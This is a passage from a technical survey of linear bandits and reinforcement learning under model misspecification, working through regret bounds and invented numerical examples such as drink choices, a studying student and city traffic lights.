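They drew ten reward vectors from this region, ran epsilon-greedy ten times on each, and found sublinear regret for all ten. Regret depended more on the largest gap than on the error. A problem with a uniform error of 9.02 and a largest gap of 12.07 had lower regret than one with an error of 0.23 and a largest gap of 50.69. The first problem's error was also larger than its minimal gap of 4.83.

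Simulations with two contexts gave the same pattern. In one case, an error of 2.11 with a largest gap of 10.53 led to less regret than an error of 1.58 with a largest gap of 25.26. In the second context, the actions have the features (2, 3), (4, 5) and (6, 7). Action 2 is halfway between the other two, so its predicted reward is always the average of theirs and can never be the highest. A problem in which action 2 is best in that context therefore cannot be in the robust region.

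The abstract of the 2026 version presents the results as an explanation of why approximate models work well in practice. The experiments don't test this, because all their reward vectors come from inside the region. They confirm the theorem on synthetic problems but don't show how often real problems satisfy its condition.

### Comparison with gap-adjusted misspecification

The four drinks in the example form four sets of three, and each set has one fit that matches it exactly. That fit extrapolates to the drink left out, whose prediction is in bold.

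| Drink left out | Neither | Lemon | Sugar | Both | Drink chosen | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | **−0.5** | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | Both | 0 |
| Lemon | 0.5 | **1.2** | 0.2 | 0.9 | Lemon | 0.7 |
| Sugar | 0.5 | 0.2 | **1.2** | 0.9 | Sugar | 0.7 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | **−0.1** | Neither | 0.4 |

Three of the four fits choose a wrong drink, so the problem is not in the robust region. A learner can fail even if it samples every drink. *Exact Risk Ratios for Weighted Data Selection in Linear Regression* (2026) proves that, with d + 1 actions, positive shares can be chosen to bring the learner's fit arbitrarily close to any average of the exact fits. In this example, each exact fit's weight is inversely proportional to the share of the drink it leaves out, so rarely sampled drinks get the worst predictions.

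Yet this problem is gap-adjusted with ρ = 5/9. Conversely, the rewards (20, 18) are in the robust region but fail the gap-adjusted condition as Liu, Yin and Wang first state it, so neither condition contains the other. Their gap-adjusted condition requires the model to predict exactly 20 for the best action, so θ must be 20/3. The model then predicts 6.7 for action 2, which is 11.3 too low, an error more than five times the gap.

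This depends on the lack of an offset. The weak form of the condition compares only predicted and true gaps, and θ = 1 predicts rewards of 3 and 1, whose gap of 2 matches the true gap exactly. With finitely many actions, every problem in the robust region satisfies the weak form for some ρ below 1. Shrinking the weights of any exact fit far enough ensures that no predicted gap is larger than the true one. All predicted gaps remain positive, so each is at least some fraction 1 − ρ of the true gap. If any ρ below 1 is allowed, the weak form requires only that some weights rank the best action first, whereas the robust region requires this of every fit the data could produce.

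The regret guarantees for gap-adjusted problems need a much smaller ρ, but even a small ρ does not guarantee that a problem is in the robust region. A constructed example has three actions at x = 0, 0.01 and 1, with features (1, x) and true rewards 0.02, 0.01 and 1. The line that predicts a reward of x is exact except for an error of 0.02 on the action at 0, whose gap is 0.98, so ρ ≈ 0.02. This is below the limit of 1/(16√2) ≈ 0.044 that *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* proves for phased elimination with two features. But a line fitted only to the first two actions predicts −0.98 for the best one. Phased elimination avoids this because it spreads its samples out, whereas the robust region's definition also covers badly chosen samples.

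### Limits of the robust region

Whether a problem is in the region depends on its true rewards, which are unknown. Checking this from data would generally require accurate estimates of all the rewards, which would already identify the best action. The condition is more useful when someone knows the general shape of the reward in advance. For example, a shopkeeper may be sure that customers prefer faster delivery without knowing how much each saved day is worth. If the features are (1, x), where x is delivery speed, this knowledge is enough to show that the problem is in the region.

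The zero point of the rewards can also matter. Subtracting 10 from both rewards in (20, 3) gives (10, −7), which leaves the decision problem and the gap unchanged. But the exact fits are now 3.3 and −7, and the fit of −7 ranks the wrong action first. A constant feature removes this dependence but adds one more weight to fit.

Each additional action makes the condition harder to meet. If the best action stays the same, all the old inequalities still apply, every old exact fit must also rank the new action below the best one, and there are new exact fits to check. With the features (1, x), the region contains only rewards that always increase or always decrease with x. If the rewards of K actions were in random order, they would fall in the region with probability 2/K!, which is one third for three actions and about one in 1.8 million for ten. Real rewards are seldom in random order, but the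 calculation shows how much the condition depends on well-chosen features.

There can also be too many exact fits to check one by one. Four drinks with three features give four fits, but 10,000 actions with 100 features can give more than 10²⁴¹. Applying the test at that size requires a structural argument, such as the one for increasing rewards.

Other model classes can have a much larger robust region. For two actions, Banerjee and Gopalan describe a model that can express only that one action is better than the other by a fixed small margin. Almost every pair of true rewards is safe under this model, because the nearest prediction always ranks the better action first. They generalise this to K actions, where almost every reward vector becomes safe as the margin shrinks. However, the general model loses the main benefit of features because it has K − 1 free dimensions, almost as many as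 there are actions.

Banerjee and Gopalan prove that being in the region is sufficient for √T regret, but not that it is necessary. A problem outside the region has at least one mix of actions that leads to a wrong choice, but a particular algorithm may never settle on that mix.

### Where the estimates settle

Whether it does depends on the feedback loop between the learner's choices and its fit. The economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo (2016) describe the resting points of such loops in *Berk–Nash Equilibrium*. For a single learner with a linear model and normally distributed noise of constant variance, a set of shares p and weights θ is in equilibrium if two conditions hold:

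- the weights θ minimise the squared error Σᵢ pᵢ(μᵢ − φᵢ·θ)² under these shares;
- every action with a positive share has the highest prediction under θ.

The general definition of Berk–Nash equilibrium covers several interacting agents, allows uncertainty among equally good fits, and measures fit by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which quantifies how far one probability distribution is from another. Esponda and Pouzo show that if the behaviour of agents who learn by Bayes' rule settles down, it settles at such an equilibrium, but the definition does not require the actions chosen there to be the best ones.

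Two actions, with features 3 and 1, are enough to show every possible outcome. The last two reward vectors in the table are constructed so that the table includes them all.

| True rewards | Fit to action 1 | Fit to action 2 | Where a greedy learner settles | Loss per round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (20, 3) | 6.7 | 3 | Action 1 | 0 |
| (20, 18) | 6.7 | 18 | Action 1 | 0 |
| (3, 20) | 1 | 20 | Action 1 | 17 |
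| (20, −3) | 6.7 | −3 | Either action, depending on early data | 0 or 23 |
| (−3, 1) | −1 | 1 | A mix with 10% of rounds on action 1 | 0.4 |

With (20, −3), the data from each action support the estimate that favours that action. A learner with data mostly on action 2 has a negative weight, predicts an even lower reward for action 1, and so stays with action 2. With (−3, 1), the data from each action make the other look better. The weight converges to zero, where both predictions are zero, but the learner keeps switching between the two actions and its regret still grows linearly.

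When there are several features, an equilibrium can also rest on beliefs that the learner never tests. A greedy learner that drinks only plain water ("neither") is in equilibrium with the weights (0.5, −0.3, −0.3), since they fit the one drink it takes and rank that drink first. But very little exploration is enough to upset this equilibrium. Suppose an epsilon-greedy learner chooses "neither" in almost every round and spreads its rare random choices evenly over all four drinks. Its fit is then close to the average of three exact fits, one leaving out lemon, one sugar and one "both". That average predicts 0.5 for "neither", 0.53 for each single addition and 0.57 for "both", so the learner switches to "both". The prediction for "both" then rises towards its true value of 0.9, and the learner keeps choosing it.

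Epsilon-greedy therefore finds the best drink here even though the problem lies outside the robust region. It may take a while, because early data on lemon and sugar count against "both" until the learner has tried "both" at least three quarters as often as each of those drinks. If the learner starts with ten tries of each of the other three drinks and explores with probability 1/√t, this takes about 3,600 rounds, ignoring noise.

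## Adding missing features or accepting a weaker comparison

When the errors may not be small relative to the gaps and the problem may lie outside the robust region, a learner can drop the features or add new ones until the rewards fit. It can also keep its model and measure regret against a weaker benchmark than the best action.

### A test for linearity

If rewards are exactly linear, an exact fit to d actions also predicts the reward of every other action correctly. Ghosh and colleagues turn this into a test:

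1. Take d + 1 actions n times each.
2. Fit a linear model to the first d of them and compute the range of rewards that it allows for the last one.
3. Compute a second range for the last action from its own average reward.
4. If the two ranges overlap, run LinUCB for the remaining rounds. Otherwise, ignore the features and estimate each action separately.

In the example with four drinks, d + 1 is 4, so the test covers every drink. A fit that matches the rewards of any three drinks exactly is off by 1.0 on the fourth. A small sample is enough to detect this error, and the learner then drops the features and soon finds "both".

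With more actions, the test samples only a few of them, so it works only if the misfit is widespread. Ghosh and colleagues call this condition non-sparse deviation. It requires that, with probability at least 1 − q over a random choice of d + 1 actions, the exact fit to the first d misses the reward of the last by at least some ℓ > 0. The drinks satisfy the condition with ℓ = 1 and q = 0. Noise in the recorded features also tends to cause widespread misfit. The hard example with a million nearly perpendicular feature vectors fails the condition badly, because the test can detect the misfit only if it samples the hidden action. With 11,053 features, the probability of sampling it is about 1.1%.

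If the rewards are exactly linear, the algorithm has regret of order d√T, apart from the cost of the test and a small chance of dropping the features by mistake. Under non-sparse deviation, its regret is at most of order

(d + 1)n + √(KT) + (q + κ)·T

where κ is the probability that noise hides the misfit during the test. Larger samples make κ shrink exponentially, but they have no effect on q. With probability up to q, the learner draws an unlucky set of actions, accepts the linear model and may have linear regret from then on. For 500 actions and q = 0.01, and ignoring constants, the term qT overtakes √(KT) after 5 million rounds. Ghosh and colleagues summarise their result as regret of order √(KT), which treats q as negligible.

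The choice of n also matters in practice. In an experiment on Yahoo's search-ranking data, with 500 actions and 50 features, n = 70 was enough to reject the linear model, and the algorithm avoided the high regret of LinUCB. But the test took 3,570 rounds, during which the learner made no attempt to avoid bad actions. With n = 10, the ranges were so wide that they overlapped, and the algorithm ran LinUCB. With 800 actions, n = 50 was enough and n = 10 was again too small.

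### Adding features until the model fits

A learner that rejects the linear model in this way also stops using what the features explain about the reward. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Bandits with Partially Observable Features*, keep the features and add new ones. They assume the reward is linear in a longer list of features. The learner sees only the first d and doesn't know whether any are hidden. For a fixed set of actions, any reward function satisfies this assumption, because the part of the reward that the observed features don't explain can serve as a hidden feature.

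To cover the reward vectors that the observed features cannot express, Kim and colleagues add K − d vectors b₁, b₂, … of length 1, perpendicular to one another and to all columns of Φ. The learner can compute them from the observed features alone. Any reward vector then has an exact representation

μ = Φθ + c₁b₁ + … + c_{K−d}b_{K−d}

and the number of nonzero coefficients c is called d_h.

For the four drinks, K − d is 1, and the only such vector (up to its sign) is b = (½, −½, −½, ½), in the order neither, lemon, sugar, both. With a coefficient of 0.5, it adds 0.25 to "neither" and "both" and subtracts 0.25 from the other two. These adjustments equal the errors of the even fit. The new model therefore has no misfit, but it has four weights, as many as a learner must estimate if it ignores the features.

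In general, the enlarged model has K weights for K actions, so it makes learning easier only if most of the coefficients c are zero. Kim and colleagues therefore estimate the weights with the lasso, a form of least squares that penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values and sets many weights to exactly zero. The estimation error then grows with √(d + d_h) instead of √K, apart from a logarithmic factor.

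The lasso needs data on all K actions, whereas a good bandit learner soon takes almost only one. Kim and colleagues treat the rewards of the actions not taken as missing data and fill them in with a doubly robust estimator. Suppose that the learner takes action i with probability pᵢ and that a preliminary model predicts a reward of mᵢ for it. The estimator records

- mᵢ, if the learner took another action;
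- mᵢ + (observed reward − mᵢ)/pᵢ, if the learner took action i.

If the true reward is 0.5, the prediction is 0.3 and the probability is 0.25, these values are 0.3 and, without noise, 1.1. Their probability-weighted average is 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 1.1 = 0.5. This average is correct however bad the prediction is, as long as the probabilities are right. "Doubly robust" means that either correct predictions or correct probabilities are enough to make the average correct. Here the probabilities are known because the learner makes the random draws itself. A nearly greedy learner takes most actions very rarely, so dividing by pᵢ could produce huge values. To prevent this, Kim and colleagues draw a second action from a less extreme distribution and repeat both draws until they agree, which keeps the factor 1/pᵢ at order K.

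Ignoring constants and logarithms, the resulting regret is at most

K³ + √((d + d_h)·T)

The second term ranges from √(dT), if the hidden features add nothing to the observed ones, to √(KT), the rate of a learner that ignores the features. Unlike the bounds with a term ε√d·T, this bound is sublinear in T for any size of misfit. It is consistent with the lower bound of Lattimore and colleagues, which grows linearly only while T is below about K/2. The K³ term becomes small compared with T only at much larger T. If the hidden features could change arbitrarily from round to round, no algorithm could learn.

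The method's gain over ignoring the features depends on d_h, which depends on the choice of the vectors b. Someone who knew the misfit could point b₁ in its direction, which would make d_h equal to 1. If the misfit is unknown, it will usually have some component along each of the K − d vectors, and d_h counts every nonzero component, however small. The bound is then no better than √(KT).

The K³ term comes from an initial phase of random exploration. It grows only logarithmically with T, so Kim and colleagues omit it when they summarise their rates, but it is larger than √(KT) until T exceeds K⁵, which is about 24 million rounds for 30 actions and 10 billion for 100. In simulations with 30 actions, 17 of 35 features visible and 1,200 rounds, the algorithm had lower regret than both LinUCB and a standard method without features. The theorem cannot explain this result, because the K³ term in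 the exact bound is more than four billion in these simulations.

### Many candidate features, few of which matter

A designer who suspects that a feature is missing could also supply a long list of candidates and assume that only s of them affect the reward. Dong and Yang give bounds for this approach when the linear model still has a uniform error of ε and rewards have no noise. One of their methods lists sets of s features together with possible weights. Another needs fewer reward queries because it fits the weights of each set by optimal design, so it has to eliminate only wrong sets, not wrong weights. The table applies their bounds to 100 candidate features, of which 3 matter, with ε = 0.01. The first row is the method of Lattimore and colleagues, which does not use sparsity.

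| Method | Queries, at most | Largest error in any estimated reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal design for all 100 features | 627 | 0.15 |
| Every set of 3 features, weights fitted | 3.1 million | 0.10 |
| Every set of 3 features, weights from a grid | 10 trillion | 0.04 |

Sparsity gives a modest improvement but requires a very large number of queries. With noiseless rewards, a learner could also find every reward exactly by querying each action once, so the second method is worthwhile only with more than about 3 million actions.

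A third method by Dong and Yang first compresses the features to fewer dimensions by random projection. Its error is of order (log K)^¼ · √ε, regardless of the number of features. Ignoring constants, this is smaller than ε√d only if d exceeds √(log K)/ε, which is about 370 for a million actions and ε = 0.01. Its regret bound still grows linearly with T, because restricting the weights does not remove the approximation error.

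### Comparing with the best policy in a class

The other way to avoid linear regret is to change the comparison. In a contextual problem, a policy is a rule that assigns an action to every context. Given a class Π of policies, the learner's regret against the class is

R_Π(T) = (largest total expected reward of any single policy in Π) − (total expected reward of the learner)

The learner can keep this regret small without any model of the rewards. It chooses actions at random with known probabilities. If a policy would have taken the same action, the learner credits that policy with the observed reward divided by the action's probability, and otherwise with zero. The average credit is an unbiased estimate of the policy's reward, whatever the relation between features and rewards. Theorists call this approach agnostic because it assumes nothing about that relation.

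EXP4, an algorithm by Auer, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and Schapire, gives each policy a weight that grows exponentially with its total credit, and mostly follows policies with large weights. Its regret against the best of N policies is of order √(KT log N), even if an adversary chooses the rewards. EXP4 has to track every policy separately, whereas Agarwal and colleagues (2014) search the policy class with an ordinary classification algorithm. They achieve nearly the same rate when contexts are drawn independently from a fixed distribution.

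EXP4's regret bound depends on the number of policies only through its logarithm, so a class of a million policies makes the bound less than 4 times √(KT). The bound still grows with √K, where K is the number of actions, because each random choice tests only the policies that would have made the same choice. If only one of a million actions gives a reward and the learner doesn't know which, EXP4 does no better than searching through them.

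The original problem with four drinks has no contexts, so a policy is a choice of drink. For each drink, some linear model ranks it first. The class of linear policies therefore includes choosing the best drink, and regret against the best linear policy is the same as ordinary regret.

A small change to the example makes the comparison much weaker. Suppose half of the glasses, chosen at random, already contain lemon, and the cook decides only whether to add sugar. The features and rewards are the same as before. A linear model has one weight for sugar, so a cook who follows it either always adds sugar or never does.

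| Policy | Reward without lemon | Reward with lemon | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always add sugar | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| Never add sugar | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| Add sugar only to lemon | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.70 |

EXP4 with the first two policies has sublinear regret against the class, but its average reward per round approaches 0.55, which is 0.15 less than that of the best policy overall. The misfit causes this shortfall, but it no longer appears in the regret bound because it now lowers the benchmark instead. The guarantee is still useful because it rules out settling on the worse of the two linear policies. A greedy learner could settle on that policy if it had tried sugar only in glasses without lemon.

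### Comparing with a guaranteed worst case

Some algorithms for adversarial rewards avoid the factor √K but still assume that the reward is exactly linear in each round. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, aims for a weaker assumption. In her framework, a hypothesis assigns each action a credal set, which is a closed convex set of probability distributions over outcomes, rather than a single distribution. In each round, nature may use any distribution in the chosen action's set, and its choice may depend on everything that has happened so far.

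One of Kosoy's examples is a city that sets its traffic lights every day. Residents of one neighbourhood drive to either the beach or the cinema. The expected total number of trips is constant but unknown, while the split between the two destinations varies unpredictably and may jump when the lights change. A credal set can fix the expected total and leave the split open. Her algorithm then has regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, against the best fixed setting of the lights under the worst possible split.

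Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, develop the general theory. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. For a hypothesis M, let g_M(i) be the lowest expected reward of action i under any distribution in its credal set, and let g⋆_M be the largest of these values over all actions. This is the expected reward per round that a learner could guarantee itself if it knew M. The regret is

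R_M(T) = max over environments consistent with M of [T·g⋆_M − expected total reward of the learner]

An environment is consistent with a hypothesis M if it always uses distributions from M's credal sets. Several hypotheses can be consistent with the same environment, because their credal sets may overlap. A learner with low regret for every hypothesis in its class must therefore earn, on average, nearly the highest reward guaranteed by any of them that is consistent with the environment. Kosoy describes this weaker notion of regret as a tradeoff for making weaker assumptions.

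The table gives four hypotheses about the drinks, all true by construction. When a hypothesis does not specify a reward, its guarantee is zero.

| Hypothesis | Best guarantee | Drink with that guarantee | Loss per round from always taking "neither" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every reward is within 0.25 of the even fit | 0.4 | Both | −0.1 |
| The weights (0.5, −0.3, −0.3) are exact except for "both", which is left open | 0.5 | Neither | 0 |
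| "Both" yields at least 0.8, and the rest is left open | 0.8 | Both | 0.3 |
| The four true rewards | 0.9 | Both | 0.4 |

If the class contains only the first two hypotheses, a learner can take plain water forever without regret by this measure, although its ordinary regret is 0.4 per round. Adding the third raises the standard to an average of at least 0.8, which requires taking "both" in at least three quarters of the rounds. The strength of the guarantee therefore depends on whether the class includes a true hypothesis that implies a high reward.

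### The bound and its limits

Appel and Kosoy's algorithm first estimates a distribution of outcomes for every action. It then draws its action from a distribution that balances earning reward now against gathering evidence on hypotheses that promise more. Let D(η) measure how much reward the learner may have to forgo, in the worst case, while hypotheses differ from its estimate by only about η. (Appel and Kosoy call this measure the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient.) For every hypothesis M in the class, their main theorem states that

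R_M(T) ≤ 2T·D(√(B/T)) + A + 2Tδ

Here B bounds the total squared distance between the estimates and the credal sets of any true hypothesis, and A bounds the total amount by which the estimates exceed the rewards. δ is the allowed probability that either bound fails.

The two kinds of error need separate bounds. Suppose a true hypothesis guarantees a reward of at least 0.7, the actual reward is always 0.8, and the estimate stays at 0.9. The estimate never conflicts with the hypothesis, so it adds nothing to B, but it is 0.1 too high in every round.

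To control both errors, Appel and Kosoy build their estimator as a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who bets against the current estimate whenever it lies outside the credal set. The market sets its estimates so that total wealth stays constant. A bettor with a true hypothesis profits from every large error but cannot win more than the market's total wealth, so the total error is limited. Another bettor bets that rewards will be lower than estimated, which limits overestimation.

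With N hypotheses and finitely many outcomes, B is at most log(2N/δ) and A is of order √(T log(1/δ)). So if D(η) shrinks in proportion to η, setting δ = 1/T gives regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. Appel and Kosoy also prove a partial converse, that if D(η) shrinks more slowly than every positive power of η, no algorithm can achieve regret of order Tᵖ for any p below 1.

Appel and Kosoy obtain a more concrete result for a class they call robust linear bandits. A hypothesis in this class is a vector of Z unknown numbers, and each credal set consists of the outcome distributions that satisfy W equations, each linear in the unknown numbers and, separately, in the outcome probabilities. The regret bound is of order Z√(WT), up to logarithms and two factors that describe the geometry of the credal sets. Kosoy's earlier bound had Z² in place of Z. Neither bound depends directly on the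 number of actions, though the geometric factors can be large. Appel and Kosoy do not address computational efficiency.

The theory also requires a form of realizability, in that at least one hypothesis in the class must be true. This is easier to satisfy than μ = Φθ, because a hypothesis can leave open whatever its author cannot predict. Appel and Kosoy contrast this with bounds based on a uniform error, which require a good approximation everywhere, while realistic models are often accurate only in particular regions. But the theorem gives no guarantee if nature uses a distribution outside the credal sets of every hypothesis.

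The weaker comparison does not make a hidden action easier to find either. In the hard example with a trillion actions, 22,105 features and ε = 0.1, suppose each hypothesis allows every expected reward to lie within ε of a linear prediction. The hypothesis with weights φⱼ, where j is the rewarding action, then guarantees a reward of 0.9. Over 100 billion rounds the benchmark is 90 billion, but if the rewarding action is placed at random, even the best search earns only about 5 billion on average. The regret is therefore about 85 billion, far above the 7 billion given by d√T. The result for robust linear bandits does not apply here because it covers credal sets defined by equations, while these hypotheses only set upper and lower limits on expected rewards.

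## Value functions the features cannot express in multi-step decisions

An action in a Markov decision process affects which choices the learner faces next, as well as the current reward, which is all it affects in a bandit problem. The process runs in episodes of H steps. At each step the learner observes a state s, takes an action a and receives a reward. The environment then moves to a random new state, with probabilities that depend only on the step, s and a. A policy assigns an action to every state at every step. A contextual bandit problem is the special case H = 1, with the state as the context.

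The action value Q*ₕ(s, a) is the expected total reward from step h to the end of the episode if the learner takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation

Q*ₕ(s, a) = r + E[ max over a′ of Q*ₕ₊₁(s′, a′) ]

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and all values after the last step are zero. A learner that knew these values would only have to take the action with the highest value in each state. When there are too many states to treat separately, it can approximate Q*ₕ(s, a) by φ(s, a)·θₕ, with separate weights for each step. From here on, T is the number of episodes, and regret adds up, over episodes, how much less the learner's policy is expected to earn than the optimal one.

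A common way to find the weights is fitted Q-iteration, which works backwards from the last step. At the last step, the learner fits the observed rewards by least squares. At each earlier step, it fits the observed reward plus the highest value predicted for the next state. Errors in the fitted values at one step therefore carry into the regression targets for the step before.

### A small error at the second step

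In this invented example, a student can study for zero, one or four hours before a test, and each hour reduces her reward by 0.05. The next day she can take the test or skip it. Skipping it yields 0, and taking it yields 0.5 after no study, 0.6 after one hour and 0.9 after four. Studying for four hours and taking the test is best, with a total reward of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.70.

The second-step features show whether she takes the test and whether she prepared for more than one hour, but they do not distinguish zero hours from one. The best weights predict 0.55 for both and 0.9 after four hours, so the uniform error is 0.05. The first-step features are a constant 1 and the number of hours, and the true first-step values are exactly linear in them, at 0.5 plus 0.05 per hour.

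Suppose the learner has data on zero and one hour only, in equal amounts.

| Hours | Reward of the test | Second-step prediction | First-step target | First-step prediction | True value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.9 | no data | no data | 0.35 | 0.70 |

The second-step model misses the benefit of the first hour of preparation, but the learner still counts the penalty for that hour, so it wrongly ranks zero hours above one. When the first-step line is extended to four hours, its prediction is off by 0.35, seven times the original error. The learner chooses not to prepare and loses 0.20 per episode. More data on zero and one hour would not help, because the second-step prediction is the same for both in any mix, so the fitted line always falls by 0.05 per hour.

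Every second-step fit ranks taking the test above skipping it, so the choice on the day of the test is always correct, and that step alone is a contextual bandit problem in the robust region. But the first step compares values in different states, which requires more than a correct ranking of actions within each state.

### Three assumptions about the misfit

Theorists have extended the uniform error to multi-step decisions in at least three ways, and these lead to very different guarantees. In each, ε is the largest error that the assumption allows over all states and actions.

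- **Approximately linear optimal values:** at every step, some weights predict Q*ₕ to within ε.
- **Approximately linear values for all policies:** for every policy π, some weights predict the action values under π to within ε.
- **Low inherent Bellman error:** for any next-step weights θ′ within some bounded range, some weights predict the target r + E[max φ(s′, a′)·θ′] to within ε. The smallest such ε is the inherent Bellman error.

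With a single step, all three reduce to the uniform error of a bandit problem. With more steps, the last assumption requires the features to express targets computed from wrong weights as well as right ones. In the student's problem, for example, second-step weights of 0 after little preparation and 1 after four hours give first-step targets of 0, −0.05 and 0.8. The best line misses each of these by 0.125. That is the inherent Bellman error for weights between 0 and 1, although the optimal values have an error of only 0.05.

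The benefit of this assumption is that errors add up instead of multiplying. Suppose a simulator lets the learner sample any state and action it likes, noise is negligible, and the learner uses a near-optimal design at every step. If only the optimal values are approximately linear, the targets at step h deviate from a linear function by up to ε plus the prediction error eₕ₊₁ of the next step. The usual bound for such a design then gives

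eₕ ≤ ε + √(2d) · (ε + eₕ₊₁)

With 100 features, this bound is about 15ε at the last step, 229ε at the step before and 3,258ε at the step before that. Lattimore and colleagues identify this multiplication as an obstacle to fitting values backwards over a finite number of steps, at least in a naive analysis. If the inherent Bellman error is ε, however, the targets at every step are within ε of some linear function, whatever the errors at the next step. Each step then adds at most ε(1 + √(2d)) to the total error, so the bound after three steps is about 45ε.

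### When only the optimal values are nearly linear

Finding a hidden reward is hard even with only a few actions per step, because the number of action sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. Suppose the learner makes H binary choices in a row, and exactly one of the 2ᴴ sequences ends in a reward of 1. The optimal action value is 1 along this path and 0 everywhere else. If the state–action pairs at each step have nearly perpendicular feature vectors, using the vector of the pair on the path as that step's weights approximates these values to within ε, as in the bandit version.

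Du and colleagues built their original hard problem on such a tree. With 40 steps and ε = 0.1, about 22,200 features suffice, but there are 1.1 trillion action sequences. Since each episode tests only one sequence, the search takes about 550 billion episodes on average.

In this tree the values of every policy are also nearly linear, because they too are zero off the path. The first two assumptions differ when there is no error. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári proved in 2021 that planning can be inefficient even if the optimal values are exactly linear. Even with a simulator, the number of queries can grow exponentially in the smaller of d and H when the number of actions is very large. Thus the assumption of nearly linear optimal values gives no general guarantee that worsens gradually as ε grows from zero.

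### When the values of all policies are nearly linear

For the second assumption, Lattimore and colleagues give a method that avoids fitted targets. They consider discounted problems, which have no last step and weight a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, with γ below 1. The learner has a simulator and a near-optimal design over state–action pairs. From each pair in the design, it simulates the current policy many times and averages the total rewards. It then uses least squares to extend these averages to all other pairs, switches to the policy that is greedy for the fitted values, and repeats.

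The targets here are actual returns, so an error in one fit does not enter the next fit's data. If simulation noise is small enough, each fit is within

η = ε + 3ε√(2d)

of the true values of the current policy. Repeated policy improvement turns this into an error of at most about 3η/(1 − γ) relative to the optimal values. Acting greedily on values with that error can lose up to twice as much in every step, which adds up to another factor of 2/(1 − γ) over the discounted future. The final policy is therefore within order ε√d/(1 − γ)² of the best. The number of simulated samples is of order d/(ε²(1 − γ)⁴), up to logarithms, and does not depend on the number of states.

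These factors mean that ε must be very small. With 100 features, γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, values can reach 10, and the bound guarantees a loss of at most 1 only if ε is below about 0.00004. Lattimore and colleagues believe that the factor 1/(1 − γ)² cannot be improved. They left open whether a similar result holds without a simulator, when the learner has to control its regret.

### Regret when the features can express the targets

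Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, obtain a regret bound without a simulator by making the stronger assumption that the Markov decision process is linear, meaning that both the reward and the probability of each next state are linear in φ(s, a). The expected value of any function of the next state is then also linear in φ(s, a), so the inherent Bellman error is zero. The learner need not know the transition probabilities, and there may be infinitely many states.

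Jin and colleagues' algorithm is fitted Q-iteration with LinUCB's uncertainty margin added to the prediction at every step. The algorithm works backwards from the last step, so these margins pass into the targets for earlier steps, and an action also gets a higher estimate if it leads to states whose values are uncertain. According to Jin and colleagues, directly applying a bandit algorithm to a multi-step problem gives regret that is exponential in H, the number of steps.

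They also allow the transition probabilities to be off by ε in total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability of any event. With rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, regret is then of order

√(d³H⁴T) + ε·d·H²·T

up to logarithms. One factor of H arises because an error of ε in the probabilities can change the expected future reward by order εH, and another because this can happen at each of H steps. With 100 features, 10 steps and ε = 0.0001, the misfit term is 1 per episode, out of a possible total of 10. The estimation term is not the best possible either. For exactly linear problems, *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2022) reduces it to order d√(H³T), which matches the known lower bound and is about 32 times smaller for these values of d and H.

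*Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error* assumes only that the inherent Bellman error, ε, is low. For episodes with a total reward of at most 1, its regret bound is of order Hd√T + H√d·εT. The factor √d is the same as for bandits, and errors again add up over the H steps. But the algorithm chooses the weights for all steps jointly to make the value of the first state as high as the data allow, and the paper leaves open whether this can be computed efficiently.

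### Errors in states that policies seldom reach

All these bounds depend on the worst error anywhere, including in states the learner will almost never reach. Methods that evaluate each policy by running it, as in the simulator method, can tolerate large errors in such states, but they need new data for every policy. *On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Yang, 2024) compares how many samples these methods need with how many are needed by methods that fit values or transition models. To reach an accuracy of x, the best of the methods that run each policy needs a number of samples proportional to 1/x³, while the methods that fit values or transition models need a number proportional to 1/x². For x = 0.01, ignoring constants, that is a million samples against 10,000.

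Li and Yang show that methods that fit value functions can be similarly robust while being more efficient. They assume that, for every policy, the average misfit over the states and actions the policy visits is small. With linear features, their regret bound has the same form as that of Jin and colleagues, but ε is an average error.

The condition is stricter than a bound on the average error, because it also limits the averages of the squared, cubed and fourth powers of the error to at most ε², ε³ and ε⁴. If the model is off by 1 in states that no policy visits more than once in 10,000 steps, the fourth-power limit requires ε to be at least 0.1. The condition must also hold for every policy, so one policy that heads straight for the badly modelled states is enough to violate it, as the policy that finds the reward does in the binary tree.

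The learner does not need to know ε. Li and Yang run their algorithm with guesses of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, using 1/ε′² episodes for each guess ε′. As long as the guess is at least ε, the estimated value of the resulting policies changes little from one guess to the next. When it changes by more than a set multiple of the guess, the learner returns to the previous policies and keeps them for the remaining episodes.

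### Regression that tolerates a shift in the data

Even when inherent Bellman error is low, the learner fits its values to data from earlier policies but needs them to be accurate in the states its next policy visits. In *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy show that this shift can amplify the error of least squares when the model is misspecified. Suppose some cases are up to C times as likely in use as in training (the density ratio), and some available predictor is within ε of the truth everywhere. Least squares can then have a root-mean-square error of up to ε√C in use, even with unlimited data.

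The construction uses only two predictors. With ε = 0.05 and C = 100 (numbers chosen for illustration), one predictor is off by 0.05 in every case. The other is exact in 99% of the training cases and off by 0.5 in the remaining 1%. Both have an average squared error of 0.0025, so a tiny change in favour of the second makes least squares choose it. If the new policy visits only that 1%, the error is 0.5, ten times what the first predictor would have given.

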